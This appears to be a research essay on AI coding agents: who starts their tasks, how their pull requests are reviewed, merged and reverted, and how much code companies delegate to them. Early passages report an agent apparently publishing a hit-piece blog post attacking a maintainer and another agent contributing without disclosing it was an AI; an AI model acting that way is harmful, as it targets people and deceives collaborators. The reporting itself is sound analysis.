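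If that is true, three parties contributed to the decision. Shambaugh described the improvement, the operator decided that the agent should fix scientific software, and the agent picked this project and this issue. The operator's instruction let the agent search other people's projects for work, whereas Ruth's standing rules cover only her own website. This is one of the clearest public examples of an agent choosing its own task, although the idea for the change came from a person.

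Nobody can verify the statement, though, and the operator had reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh gave 75% odds that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Those odds cover only the blog post, and the operator could have suggested matplotlib to the agent without having any part in the attack.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh also reports that the account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. That is good evidence that no one was typing each instruction, but someone could still have set the goal on Tuesday. He learned little from sorting the activity by time of day, because much of it was in response to other people. He thinks the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were online. The weekend figures have the same weakness,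 since an agent that responds to people will be more active when those people are online.

We know much less about the second account, Kai Gritun. It appeared on GitHub on 1 February and within days had opened 103 pull requests to 95 projects, including important tools for web developers. Twenty-two projects accepted some of its work. Its profile didn't say it was an AI agent, and this came to light only after it emailed a developer, apparently offering to do work.

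Kai Gritun's instructions are not public. The operator would have struggled to study 95 projects in a few days, so the agent probably picked most of the tasks. But the operator may have supplied a list of projects or told it to look for easy issues in well-known ones. The email suggests that the pull requests were at least partly a way to build a reputation. If so, a person may have chosen that goal and cared little which bugs the agent fixed.

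Chung and Hassan's method would probably label both accounts human, because neither name contains any of its keywords and both seem to have been ordinary user accounts. It would therefore count the two agents here that most plausibly chose their own work as people, and count Copilot as the initiator of tasks that people had assigned to it.

### The nearest thing to a count

There seems to be no published count of agents' pull requests by what triggered them. The closest substitute is a dataset on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system in which a developer writes a text file describing a task and the schedule or event that should start it. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 562,877 logs of these workflows from public repositories over the 90 days ending on 21 September 2026.

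| What started the run | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| A schedule | 44.9% |
| Activity on a pull request | 24.0% |
| A comment on an issue or pull request | 10.4% |
| A person starting it by hand | 8.2% |
| Activity on an issue | 4.7% |
| Other events | 7.8% |

People started fewer than one in ten of these runs by hand. But developers use this system mainly so that they don't have to start each run, and an agent that someone prompts in a terminal wouldn't appear in the logs. Some of the comments were probably direct requests from people.

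Most agents that run this way don't seem to write code either. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) examined 9,265 automated workflows that use coding agents, including many outside GitHub's system. They estimated that 38.4% were for reviewing changes, 34.4% were for triage (sorting incoming issues), and only 5.7% were mainly for implementing something. These rough estimates suggest that a typical scheduled agent produces a comment or a label more often than a pull request.

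The number of runs is also small compared with the number of pull requests by agents. The logs cover about 44,000 runs a week. In one week of August, Amplifying counted about 820,000 agent-marked pull requests on public GitHub. If every logged run had opened a pull request, those runs would account for about 5% of that total. Roughly 820,000 other runs over the 90 days left no log that the researchers could download. Including them would raise the maximum to about 13%. The real share must be much lower because so many runs only review or sort.

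Few projects have set up such workflows. Ogenrwot and colleagues searched roughly 197,000 active repositories and found that 6,345 of them, or about 3%, had one at some point in their history. Robbes and colleagues found that at least 22% of the projects in their sample had used a coding agent in some way. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most projects that use agents still start them by hand.

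These counts leave out Cursor Automations and Claude Code's scheduled tasks, which run on Cursor's and Anthropic's servers. They also leave out private repositories, where most agent pull requests are. If companies have widely set up standing instructions in those repositories, people may be choosing far fewer of the tasks than the public evidence suggests.

### What a record would need to show

A count of triggers would still miss some of the work that agents start, because an agent can file the issue that leads to a pull request. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in dotnet/runtime, a Microsoft-backed project that runs .NET programs. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failed tests and files issues about them. A second agent reads the issues, tries to repair the faults, and opens draft pull requests. A researcher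 who saw an issue behind each pull request might assume that a person had asked for the work, but people had only written the agents' standing instructions.

A third agent there reviews how the others are doing and proposes changes to their instructions. After maintainers rejected an attempt to change a cryptography test, it suggested sending such cases to the experts in that area. People reviewed and merged the new rule, which limits the work agents should take on.

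An agent can also propose work that a person gets credit for. In Microsoft's azure-dev project, a weekly agent reads reviewers' feedback and suggests improvements to the project's instructions for Copilot. In August 2026, the repository's settings stopped the agent from opening a pull request, so it saved its changes on a branch and described them in an issue. A maintainer refined the changes and merged them through another pull request.

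To sort out cases like these, researchers would need a short history of each decision. Here is what it might contain for Saturday night's fix to the booking site:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What started this run? | An alert from the monitoring tool |
| Who wrote the instruction, and when? | Ruth, in March |
| What did she ask for? | Investigate each alert and propose a fix |
| Who or what identified this bug? | The monitoring tool |
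| Who decided that it was worth fixing now? | The agent, under Ruth's instruction |
| Did a person see the change before the agent submitted it? | No |

The companies that sell agents already have some of these answers. Anthropic and Cursor must be able to tell whether a schedule, an event or a person started a cloud session, and Copilot's commit messages link to its session logs. Each company could publish a monthly count of pull requests for each type of trigger without revealing private code. If they all did, we would at least know how often agents started work without a person's prompt.

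Manji warns that an agent's own account of who made a decision isn't independent evidence. He recommends recording a person's decision through a channel that the agent can't use. Similarly, the program that starts an agent could record what triggered it before the agent begins.

Researchers would also have to read a sample of the standing instructions to see how much each one left the agent to decide.

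## What happens to a pull request after an agent opens it?

When a schedule or an alert starts an agent, review may be the first time anyone decides whether the work was worth doing. Ruth never chose to fix Saturday night's bug, but she or Tom can still read the fix on Monday and close the pull request. People's control over work they didn't choose therefore depends partly on how they review it.

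Developers merge most of what agents submit. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) studied the detailed part of AIDev, which contains 33,596 pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars. When the data was collected, developers had merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, and 6.9% were still open.

Most studies of review and quality use that dataset, so they describe the models of early and mid-2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, and people may now check their work differently. Only a few sources cover work merged in 2026.

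### Reviews by people and by software

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found recorded reviews on only 38.6% of the same 33,596 pull requests. AI agents were the only reviewers on 58.8% of the reviewed ones. A person visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of all the pull requests.

The study also reports a much higher review rate, 71.1%, for the 9,616 agent pull requests in projects for which AIDev also has pull requests by people. Software alone did 57.6% of those reviews. These are very popular projects, since AIDev took its human pull requests from projects with more than 500 stars. In all the other projects combined, only about 26% of agents' pull requests had a review.

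In the popular projects, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of each other's. But they reviewed without any help from software in only 8% of the reviewed pull requests by agents, compared with 25% of those by people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, compared with under 2% of those on people's.

If Ruth writes "@copilot fix the confirmation email too", Duma and colleagues count her comment as steering an agent, not as evaluating the code. But she must have looked at the change to notice the problem, so their figures may understate how much people evaluate code.

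The share of pull requests that get reviewed depends on what counts as a review, even within one dataset. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 24.2% of the 33,596 pull requests had at least one formal review, while 39.7% had either a review or a comment from an account other than the author's.

### A missing review doesn't mean nobody looked

Suppose Ruth gives the phone-number bug to Codex. She reads the result in Codex's workspace, asks for a correction, and rereads it before opening a pull request, which she merges thirty seconds later. GitHub shows no reviews or comments, and the pull request was open barely long enough for anyone to read it.

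*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) sampled 111,969 pull requests by agents and people from June to August 2025. Developers merged the median Codex pull request half a minute after it was opened. Popescu and colleagues suggest that the changes may have been very simple, or that people had already reviewed them elsewhere.

Tom can also read a change on GitHub and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues count such a pull request as unreviewed, because they can't tell from the record whether anybody read it. If Ruth and Tom discuss the fix at their desks, that leaves no record either.

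The opposite mistake is also possible, because the human reviews in that study include comments containing only "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which Tom could write without opening the file.

The person who reviews an agent's pull request may be the one who asked for the work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. Usually one developer both reviewed and fixed the code, and nobody else on the project saw it. That is better than no review, but if Ruth misunderstood the manager's complaint when she wrote the prompt, she will probably accept a fix based on the same misunderstanding.

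### Review in 2026

The best evidence on how review has changed comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which collected the full history, up to February 2026, of 2,860 public projects with pull requests by both agents and people. In mid-2025, developers merged more than half of the agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for people's pull requests.

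Merging also slowed down. The median agent pull request was merged after about 20 minutes in May 2025 and after two to three hours in early 2026. For people's pull requests, the wait rose from about five hours to eight.

Developers may have become more careful with agents, or they may have switched tools. Codex was new in mid-2025 and very widely used, and its users could read the code before a pull request existed. If some of them moved to agents that open the pull request first, more of their checking would have become visible on GitHub, even if they checked no more than before. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite trend in individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

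Their figures also show who did the reviewing. The table gives the average across projects for merged pull requests over the whole period.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent's pull request, "the author" usually means the developer who set the agent to work. If the agent is counted as the author instead, the developer's review is independent, and agents' work gets more independent review than people's. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is checking her own work, and independent review is much rarer. In Ruth's case, the agent seems more like a tool when she typed a detailed prompt, and more like the author when an alert started it while she slept.

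Projects also seem to choose which changes to review by type. Those that merged some work without review skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate varied much less across types, from 8% to 14%.

Amplifying has more recent data, from small samples. It checks whether merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer other than the author, and includes only projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Of 230 agent pull requests that developers merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026, 55.7% had such a reviewer, compared with 44% of 268 merged between 30 July and 28 August. The December edition of its report says that most merged agent work "still passes a human", but its own 44% figure contradicts this.

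The 12% from Agarwal and colleagues is consistent with this because they count the author's own participation as human review. By Amplifying's standard, about three-quarters of the agents' pull requests in the table above had no reviewer.

The fall from 55.7% to 44% is larger than chance would usually produce in two random samples of this size. But Amplifying limits how much any one project can contribute, and the mix of tools may have changed between the samples. A different mix could change the overall rate because review rates differ widely between tools. In the earlier sample, people other than the author reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests, 78.3% of Copilot's, 41.7% of Devin's, 38.7% of Codex's and 33.3% of Claude Code's.

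Neither total measures how often people review a typical agent pull request. Claude Code accounted for about 78% of the agent-marked pull requests in October. If it had accounted for the same share of the earlier sample, that sample's total would have been at most about 45%.

The account that opens the pull request explains some of the gap between tools. If Ruth reviews a fix from Copilot's account, she counts as a reviewer other than the author. If Claude Code submits the fix in her name, she is the author, so only Tom's review would count. Even if she read both fixes with equal care, Copilot's work would look better supervised. But the account can't explain the whole gap, because Devin has its own account and a low review rate, while Cursor usually works under the developer's name and has the highest rate.

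### What changes before the merge

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without Claude Code. The Claude Code pull requests date from 24 February to 30 April 2025, the tool's first two months.

Developers merged 475 of the Claude Code pull requests, and 261 of those (54.9%) had only a single commit, meaning nobody changed them after submission. The share was 58.5% for the developers' other merged pull requests, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, 46% of the pull requests developers submitted with Claude Code were merged unchanged. These figures exclude any corrections developers made before opening the pull request.

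The other 214 merged pull requests needed changes. Watanabe and colleagues read the later commits and sorted them by purpose, sometimes into more than one group:

- 47.7% of these pull requests had a bug fix.
- 29.0% had updates to documentation.
- 27.1% had refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.
- 23.4% had corrections to style.

Some of the bugs came from code that continued after an error when it should have stopped. In one project, Claude Code wrote a program that only gave a warning when it couldn't handle a file properly, and a later commit made it stop. In another pull request, the installation guide still listed optional software that the change had made unnecessary. Claude also helped with the corrections, co-authoring later commits in 41.1% of the revised pull requests.

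Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for a narrower kind of revision in 364 merged pull requests by five agents, from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. In 28 cases the agent revised its work after a reviewer gave feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits of their own, so 15.4% had visible human involvement. The researchers saw neither in 288 cases (79.1%), and the remaining 20 were unclear.

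A pull request without a feedback loop may still have had a careful review, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong gives the agent nothing to revise. The 15.4% also isn't comparable with the 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests that changed after submission, because a developer can find a mistake and push a correction before any reviewer comments.

The result also depends heavily on the mix of tools. Reviewers visibly shaped 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and 25 of Devin's 107, but only 1 of Codex's 167. Without Codex, the overall share would be 28%.

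Reviewers in this sample mostly dealt with missing tests, settings for automated checks and local conventions, and less often had to fix the code's core functionality.

### How often developers accept agents' work

Developers in the Claude Code study merged 83.8% of the pull requests they made with the agent and 91.0% of those they made without it. This is one of the fairer comparisons because the people and projects are the same on both sides, but the tasks differed. Among the merged pull requests that the researchers classified, 18.8% of those made with Claude Code included changes to tests, compared with 4.5% of those made without it.

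In AIDev's first comparison with human work, Li and colleagues also found that developers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, according to Popescu and colleagues. The comparison covered 7,122 pull requests in projects with more than 500 stars, and the gap was especially clear for harder tasks such as new features and bug fixes. Agents did let developers submit far more work. One developer opened 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after opening 176 in three years without one.

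Popescu and colleagues found that, in their own broader sample, developers merged pull requests from Claude Code and Codex more often than those from people, and merged those from Copilot and Devin less often.

Merge rates for the same tool also differ a lot between studies. The table compares AIDev with two other sources. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 agent pull requests from 489 Python projects up to 20 November 2025. The last column comes from Amplifying's count in June 2026.

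| Tool | AIDev, to July 2025 | Python projects, to November 2025 | Public GitHub, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% | 87.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75.8% | 91.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% | 61.3% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% | 80.5% |

Claude Code rises from third to first, and Copilot from last to third. Better models and the choice of projects could each explain part of this. The calculation also differs, since the AIDev column counts pull requests that were still open as unmerged and the Python column excludes them.

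A tool's merge rate also depends on when it opens the pull request. For this reason, LogicStar, which runs a public dashboard of agents' pull requests, warns against judging quality by merge rate. In the earlier example, where Ruth likes half of each agent's ten fixes, Copilot's merge rate would be 50% and Codex's would be 100%, because the five Codex fixes she rejected never became pull requests.

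Many developers also merge their own agents' work. In the sample from summer 2025, about 75% of Codex's pull requests were in projects with no stars, compared with 40.5% of people's. Most such projects are probably personal. If Ruth asks an agent to improve her own recipe website, she has no one else to persuade, and she will rarely open a pull request she doesn't intend to merge. Amplifying says its merge rates include this kind of work.

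The share of agents' pull requests that gets accepted varies widely between projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software run faster. Projects that had earlier merged no more than 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The most accepting projects took 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those they merged had no third-party review. A high merge rate in such projects could mean that agents do good work there, or that one person approves everything.

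In the Python projects, developers also generally accepted agents' work more often when the task was narrow and well defined than when it required a broad understanding of the project. So an agent that people use mainly to correct documentation could easily have a higher acceptance rate than one they trust with a payment system.

### Why developers reject it

Reviewers often don't explain why they reject a pull request. Of the 92 Claude Code pull requests that developers closed without merging, 59 had no comment giving a reason. In 11 cases someone had solved the problem another way, and 5 pull requests existed only to run the automated checks. Watanabe and colleagues found a clear technical fault in 4, including one that broke the user interface. The developer closed one more because of doubts about Claude's output.

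More than 4 of the 92 may have been bad. Developers may well close a pull request without comment when they see that an agent has produced nonsense, so poor work could be more common among the unexplained cases.

Peralta and colleagues have the same difficulty with their sample of 353 rejected pull requests from five agents. They attributed 126 rejections (35.7%) to agent failures, because tests failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 110 were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 had no visible reason. They conclude that agent failures were not the main cause of rejection. But these failures made up 53% of the rejections with a known cause, and would make up 69% of all rejections if all the unexplained ones were failures too.

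This sample also shows why it is hard to select pull requests that a person has definitely judged. Peralta and colleagues describe every pull request in the sample as human-reviewed, yet many of the unexplained ones had no comments. Their filter seems to have removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed but kept some that had no review.

The reasons for rejection again varied by tool. Where the cause was known, the agent was at fault in 74% of Codex's rejections and 35% of Devin's. Codex's users could discard duplicates and abandoned ideas before opening a pull request, so perhaps a larger share of the ones they opened failed for technical reasons.

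Other studies have found a similar mixture of reasons why pull requests aren't merged. Farrag cites one in which the most common were reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Developers were also less likely to merge larger changes.

### Reverts, security and rewriting

Merged code can still be bad, because problems may appear only once people use it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), published in September, followed AIDev's merged pull requests for 90 days and compared them with pull requests that people submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. It measured, among other things, how often developers reverted (undid) a change.

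| Who made the change | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | Up to 3,076 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ from people's by more than chance would explain. The agents' combined revert rate is 7.7%, much lower than people's, because of Codex, which accounts for about three-quarters of their pull requests. The other four agents have a combined rate of 13.0%, slightly higher than people's.

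Codex's low rate may also be partly due to the projects it worked in. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that agents also worked in. Those projects had only 9,750 agent pull requests in total, so at least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests in the table must come from other projects.

To find reverts, Kraishan took the file each pull request changed most and searched later commits to that file for messages that looked like a revert. In a busy project, such a commit might undo somebody else's change. A quiet project would have fewer of these false matches, and so a lower measured revert rate, even if its code was no better. The method also misses cases in which a developer rewrites a bad fix without calling it a revert.

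Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain patterns that pose a security risk, such as a password written directly into the code. Kraishan searched 8,933 pull requests and found at least one risky pattern in 2.9% of the agents' and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people's, so there was more code to search. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible. A risky pattern isn't always a real vulnerability, and this kind of search misses flaws that depend on how different parts of a program work together.

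Kraishan's measure of later rewriting needs even more care. It divides the number of later commits to the most-changed file by the number of lines in the original pull request:

later commits per 100 changed lines = 100 × later commits ÷ changed lines

By this measure, Claude Code's work needed far less attention than people's, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3, but nearly all of this apparent advantage comes from the size of the pull requests. If a five-line fix and a 500-line booking calendar each need two later commits, the fix scores 40 and the calendar scores 0.4. At the typical size of each group's pull requests, both medians correspond to roughly two or three later commits.

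Popescu and colleagues tracked individual lines of code and got a result less favourable to agents. They took 1,560 commits from each of five agents and from people, and checked the lines after three days, one week and three weeks. People's new lines were more likely to survive unchanged, and developers reworked a larger share of the agents' code. The differences were statistically significant but small.

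The two studies can both be right. Kraishan counts a commit that corrects one word the same as a commit that replaces the whole file, whereas Popescu and colleagues count lines. They also measure from an agent's first real commit rather than from the merge, so some of the rework may have been ordinary revision during review. And if an agent writes a first draft that a developer then improves, one would expect more rewriting even if nothing went wrong.

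In the Python study, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, and traced which ones had introduced bugs. Agents did about as well as people or better, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

These results suggest that agents' merged code in 2025 was usually about as reliable as people's, at least in popular projects and after whatever checking it received. They are much weaker evidence about code that nobody had checked.

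A project could still end up with more problems because it has more code. Milanese and colleagues cite a study comparing projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that hadn't. Adopters sped up a lot for a while, but their code had a lasting increase in complexity and in warnings from automated checkers. Counting faults per pull request wouldn't reveal this, because the number of pull requests could double while each one was as good as before.

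### Tests, and the trouble with averages

Much of the agents' work that Milanese and colleagues examined dates from 2026. Their October study covers 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java projects from January 2025 to April 2026. Agents were involved in 18,375 of these pull requests, and developers merged 40% of those in the last two months of the period.

Across the whole dataset, agents changed tests in 60.1% of their pull requests and people in 59.4% of theirs. But among pull requests of the same size in the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved. In a project where people change tests in half of their pull requests, those involving an agent would change tests about 62% of the time.

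An overall average can hide such a difference, or even reverse it. For example, suppose agents work mostly on a hobby website with few tests, and people work mostly on a payment library with many.

| Pull requests that change tests | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby website | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Payment library | 320 of 400 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both together | 340 of 500 (68%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

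Agents test more than people do within each project, but less when all projects are combined. Comparisons of merge rates, reviews or reverts could reverse in the same way, so studies that compare agents and people within the same projects deserve more weight.

Agents mostly added tests and were less likely than people to modify or delete existing ones, which requires understanding what an old test was for. If Ruth makes phone numbers optional, the agent may add a test for a blank number but leave an old one that expects an error. If that pattern is common, test suites will grow and someone will eventually have to clean them up.

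The agents' new tests seemed about as good as people's in most respects. In the 95 projects the researchers could build, the researchers found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests ran. When a pull request contained only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they were meant to check, but this result comes from only 11 projects.

The Java study also found that developers merged agents' pull requests much faster than people's, after a median of 0.6 hours compared with 9.7. These figures are taken over all the projects, so they may have the same weakness as the overall figures for tests. The median project has three stars and three contributors, and if agents do much of their work in projects where one developer merges everything immediately, agents' pull requests will look fast. Watanabe and colleagues compared the same developers in the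 same projects and found no significant difference, with a median of 1.23 hours when developers used Claude Code and 1.04 when they didn't.

No published study seems to have followed work from 2026 long enough to count reverts. The Java pull requests from March and April have been in use for more than seven months, so researchers could already run Kraishan's 90-day check on them.

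## How far have the companies that delegate most gone?

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Several other firms have also handed much of their coding to agents, but their published figures don't show how many tasks the agents chose. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August.

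The firms count different things, so the table gives the unit for each figure. Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI sell coding agents. Stripe processes payments, and Ramp provides company cards and expense software.

| Company | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code written by Claude | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Over 90% | Code contributions written by Claude | September 2026 |
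| Anthropic | 26% | AI research and development work led by Claude | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | 100% | Code in one product | February 2026 |
| Cursor | 35%, later 56% | Merged pull requests from cloud agents | February and July 2026 |
| Ramp | About 30% | Merged pull requests from its own agent, in its front-end and back-end repositories | January 2026 |
| Stripe | Over 1,300 a week | Merged pull requests with no human-written code | February 2026 |

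### What the code figures count

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a lower figure, putting Claude's share of the code merged in May at more than 80%. That share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025, according to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.

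Part of the gap may come from differences in which code is counted. The Decoder reports that the share rises above 90% if scripts and experiments are included along with production code. Ruth might run a script once to count last month's bookings, then delete it. An agent can easily write the whole script because nobody has to maintain it.

The September figure comes from the document Anthropic filed in October for its share offering. LeMagIT reported it under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude." Claude's share has probably risen by several points since May if "code contributions" means merged code, but it may hardly have changed if the term includes scripts and experiments.

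Anthropic has also reported how much code each engineer produces, and those figures are hard to reconcile with the reported shares of code written by Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an eightfold rise in the code merged per engineer per day. In the October filing, Anthropic said the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, the tenth written by people would be over 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything by hand.

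Engineers who spend their days directing agents surely aren't typing more than four times as much code as before. If they type no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share must be at least 1 − 1/45, or about 98%. So either the true share is well above 90%, Anthropic missed some of Claude's work, or the two figures cover different kinds of code.

OpenAI reached 100% in an experiment that required it. *Harness engineering* (2026), by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI, describes a team that decided to build an internal product without writing any code by hand. In five months the team, which began with three engineers, used Codex to produce about a million lines of code and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The repository was empty at the start, so Codex did not have to understand years of code written by other people. A small team can evidently build a new product this way, but we can learn little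 from the experiment about the rest of OpenAI's code.

### What the pull request figures count

Truell wrote in February 2026 that agents running in the cloud created 35% of the pull requests Cursor merged. Developers there could also use agents on their own computers, which the figure excludes, so the total share drafted by agents was probably a good deal higher.

Daily News' *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated* gives the later figure of 56% and puts the December share at 10%. In between, an Anthropic (2026) page for a conference talk in May gave the share as "30%+", which was probably the February figure of 35% rounded down. A rise from 10% to 35% in about two months is fast but believable at a company whose staff were building the cloud agent. The 56% deserves less weight because it comes from a short second-hand summary.

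Ramp's engineers reported in January 2026 that their in-house agent, Inspect, wrote about 30% of the pull requests merged into the company's front-end and back-end repositories. Like Cursor's figure, this one leaves out code from other agents.

Stripe publishes a count instead of a share. According to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, its engineers merge more than 1,300 pull requests a week that were written entirely by its agents, called minions. Port's *Inside the Software Factory* notes that Stripe hasn't disclosed the size of its engineering staff, so outsiders can't calculate the share. The count is also less remarkable than it sounds. Cherny said he had shipped 49 pull requests in two days, all written by Claude, and eleven engineers working at that pace would match Stripe's weekly count in five working days.

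Stripe's count leaves out pull requests in which an engineer corrected the minion's code, so it understates how much the company uses the agents. Stripe hasn't published how many runs its engineers threw away. That number would help show how reliable the agents are.

### How a minion fixes a test

Suppose Ruth worked at Stripe, and one of her tests had begun to fail at random. Stripe describes a process that would go roughly like this:

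1. Stripe's automated checks detect the flaky test and create a ticket, which has a button for starting a minion. Ruth clicks it.
2. The minion gets its own cloud machine, with Stripe's code already loaded, within about 10 seconds. Before the model does anything, ordinary software follows links in the request and collects the relevant documents.
3. The agent finds the fault and edits the code.
4. A fixed program runs the linters, which takes under five seconds, and pushes the branch.
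5. Stripe's servers run a selection of tests from a collection of more than three million. Some failures have an automatic repair. The minion gets one attempt at fixing the others, and then the tests run a second and last time.
6. The branch goes back to Ruth, even if tests are still failing. She can give the minion more instructions, edit the code herself, or open the pull request and ask another engineer to review it.

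Tickets are only one way to start a minion. Engineers most often tag one in a Slack conversation, and it can then read the whole thread. They can also use the command line, a web page, or buttons in several of Stripe's internal tools. A single emoji reaction can also start one, according to Vo's (2026) interview with the Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski.

A minion doesn't need permission for each action because Stripe limits the damage it could do. Its machine has no access to real customer data or to the systems that move money, and can't freely connect to the internet. An internal server offers nearly 500 tools for tasks such as searching code and reading tickets, but a minion gets only a small set unless an engineer adds more. Stripe also has a control to stop agents from using those tools destructively.

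Stripe's engineers write what they call a blueprint, in which some steps are agent loops ("Implement task") and others are plain code ("Push changes"). Running the linter from code, for example, ensures that the agent can't skip it. Stripe found that handling predictable steps this way saves money and gives the agent fewer chances to go wrong. It limits test runs to two for a similar reason, since it thinks further rounds bring diminishing returns.

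At Stripe, an engineer decides on the work, the minion writes the code, the engineer submits it and a colleague approves it. Agents therefore draft the pull requests but don't open them, and InfoQ (2026) likewise reports that people review all of them. The flaky test is a borderline case, because a machine found the problem and suggested using an agent, and Ruth contributed only one click. Stripe could presumably remove that click with little programming, and then the only human decision before the review would be to set the rule that starts the agent.

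### Writing 90% of the code and starting little of the work

The gap between writing and starting is easiest to see with invented numbers. Imagine a team that merges 20 pull requests in a week.

| How the work began | Pull requests | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| A developer prompts an agent on her own computer | 10 | 3,200 |
| A developer assigns an issue to a cloud agent | 4 | 360 |
| A nightly schedule starts a cloud agent, which picks a failing test | 2 | 40 |
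| A developer writes the code by hand | 4 | 400 |
| Total | 20 | 4,000 |

Agents wrote 90% of the lines and drafted 80% of the pull requests. Cloud agents made 30% of the pull requests. But agents chose only two of the 20 tasks, which account for 10% of the pull requests and 1% of the lines. The team could truthfully publish any of these figures. If its developers also prompted an agent for the four tasks they coded by hand, the share of lines written by agents would rise to 100%, but the tasks agents chose would still account for 10% of the pull requests and 1% of the lines.

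Work in real sessions seems to divide the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But the study looked at interactive sessions, in which someone is there to make decisions, so it is a poor guide to work that starts on a schedule.

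Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers and found that they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn about the codebase. Here too, someone usually has a problem or a question before the agent starts.

OpenAI's experiment went further. Its engineers still set the priorities, but they also had Codex run regular background tasks that looked for code that departed from the team's rules and opened pull requests to fix it. The agent therefore chose which code to change. People could review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and they could then merge automatically. Lopopolo doesn't say how many of these pull requests there were. Cleanup is also probably the easiest kind of work to let an agent choose, because a rule already defines what needs fixing.

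### What it means for Claude to lead the work

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, up from below 1% in February. That estimate comes closer than any share of code to measuring how much work agents start, but leading work is different from starting it. If a researcher asks which of two training methods works better, and Claude plans a week of experiments, runs them and writes up the answer, Claude has arguably led work that a person chose.

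Anthropic's own models did the rating, which makes the figure hard to interpret. A model and a person may judge differently how much of a project the AI led. If Anthropic used a newer model to rate August than to rate February, that change could account for some of the rise. An increase of at least 26-fold is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but growth can't continue at that rate for long, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%.

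Another internal test suggests that Claude is getting better at this kind of decision. According to The Next Web, the experiment tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. However, it was choosing steps within existing projects, which is a smaller decision than choosing the project.

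### Much more code, somewhat faster progress

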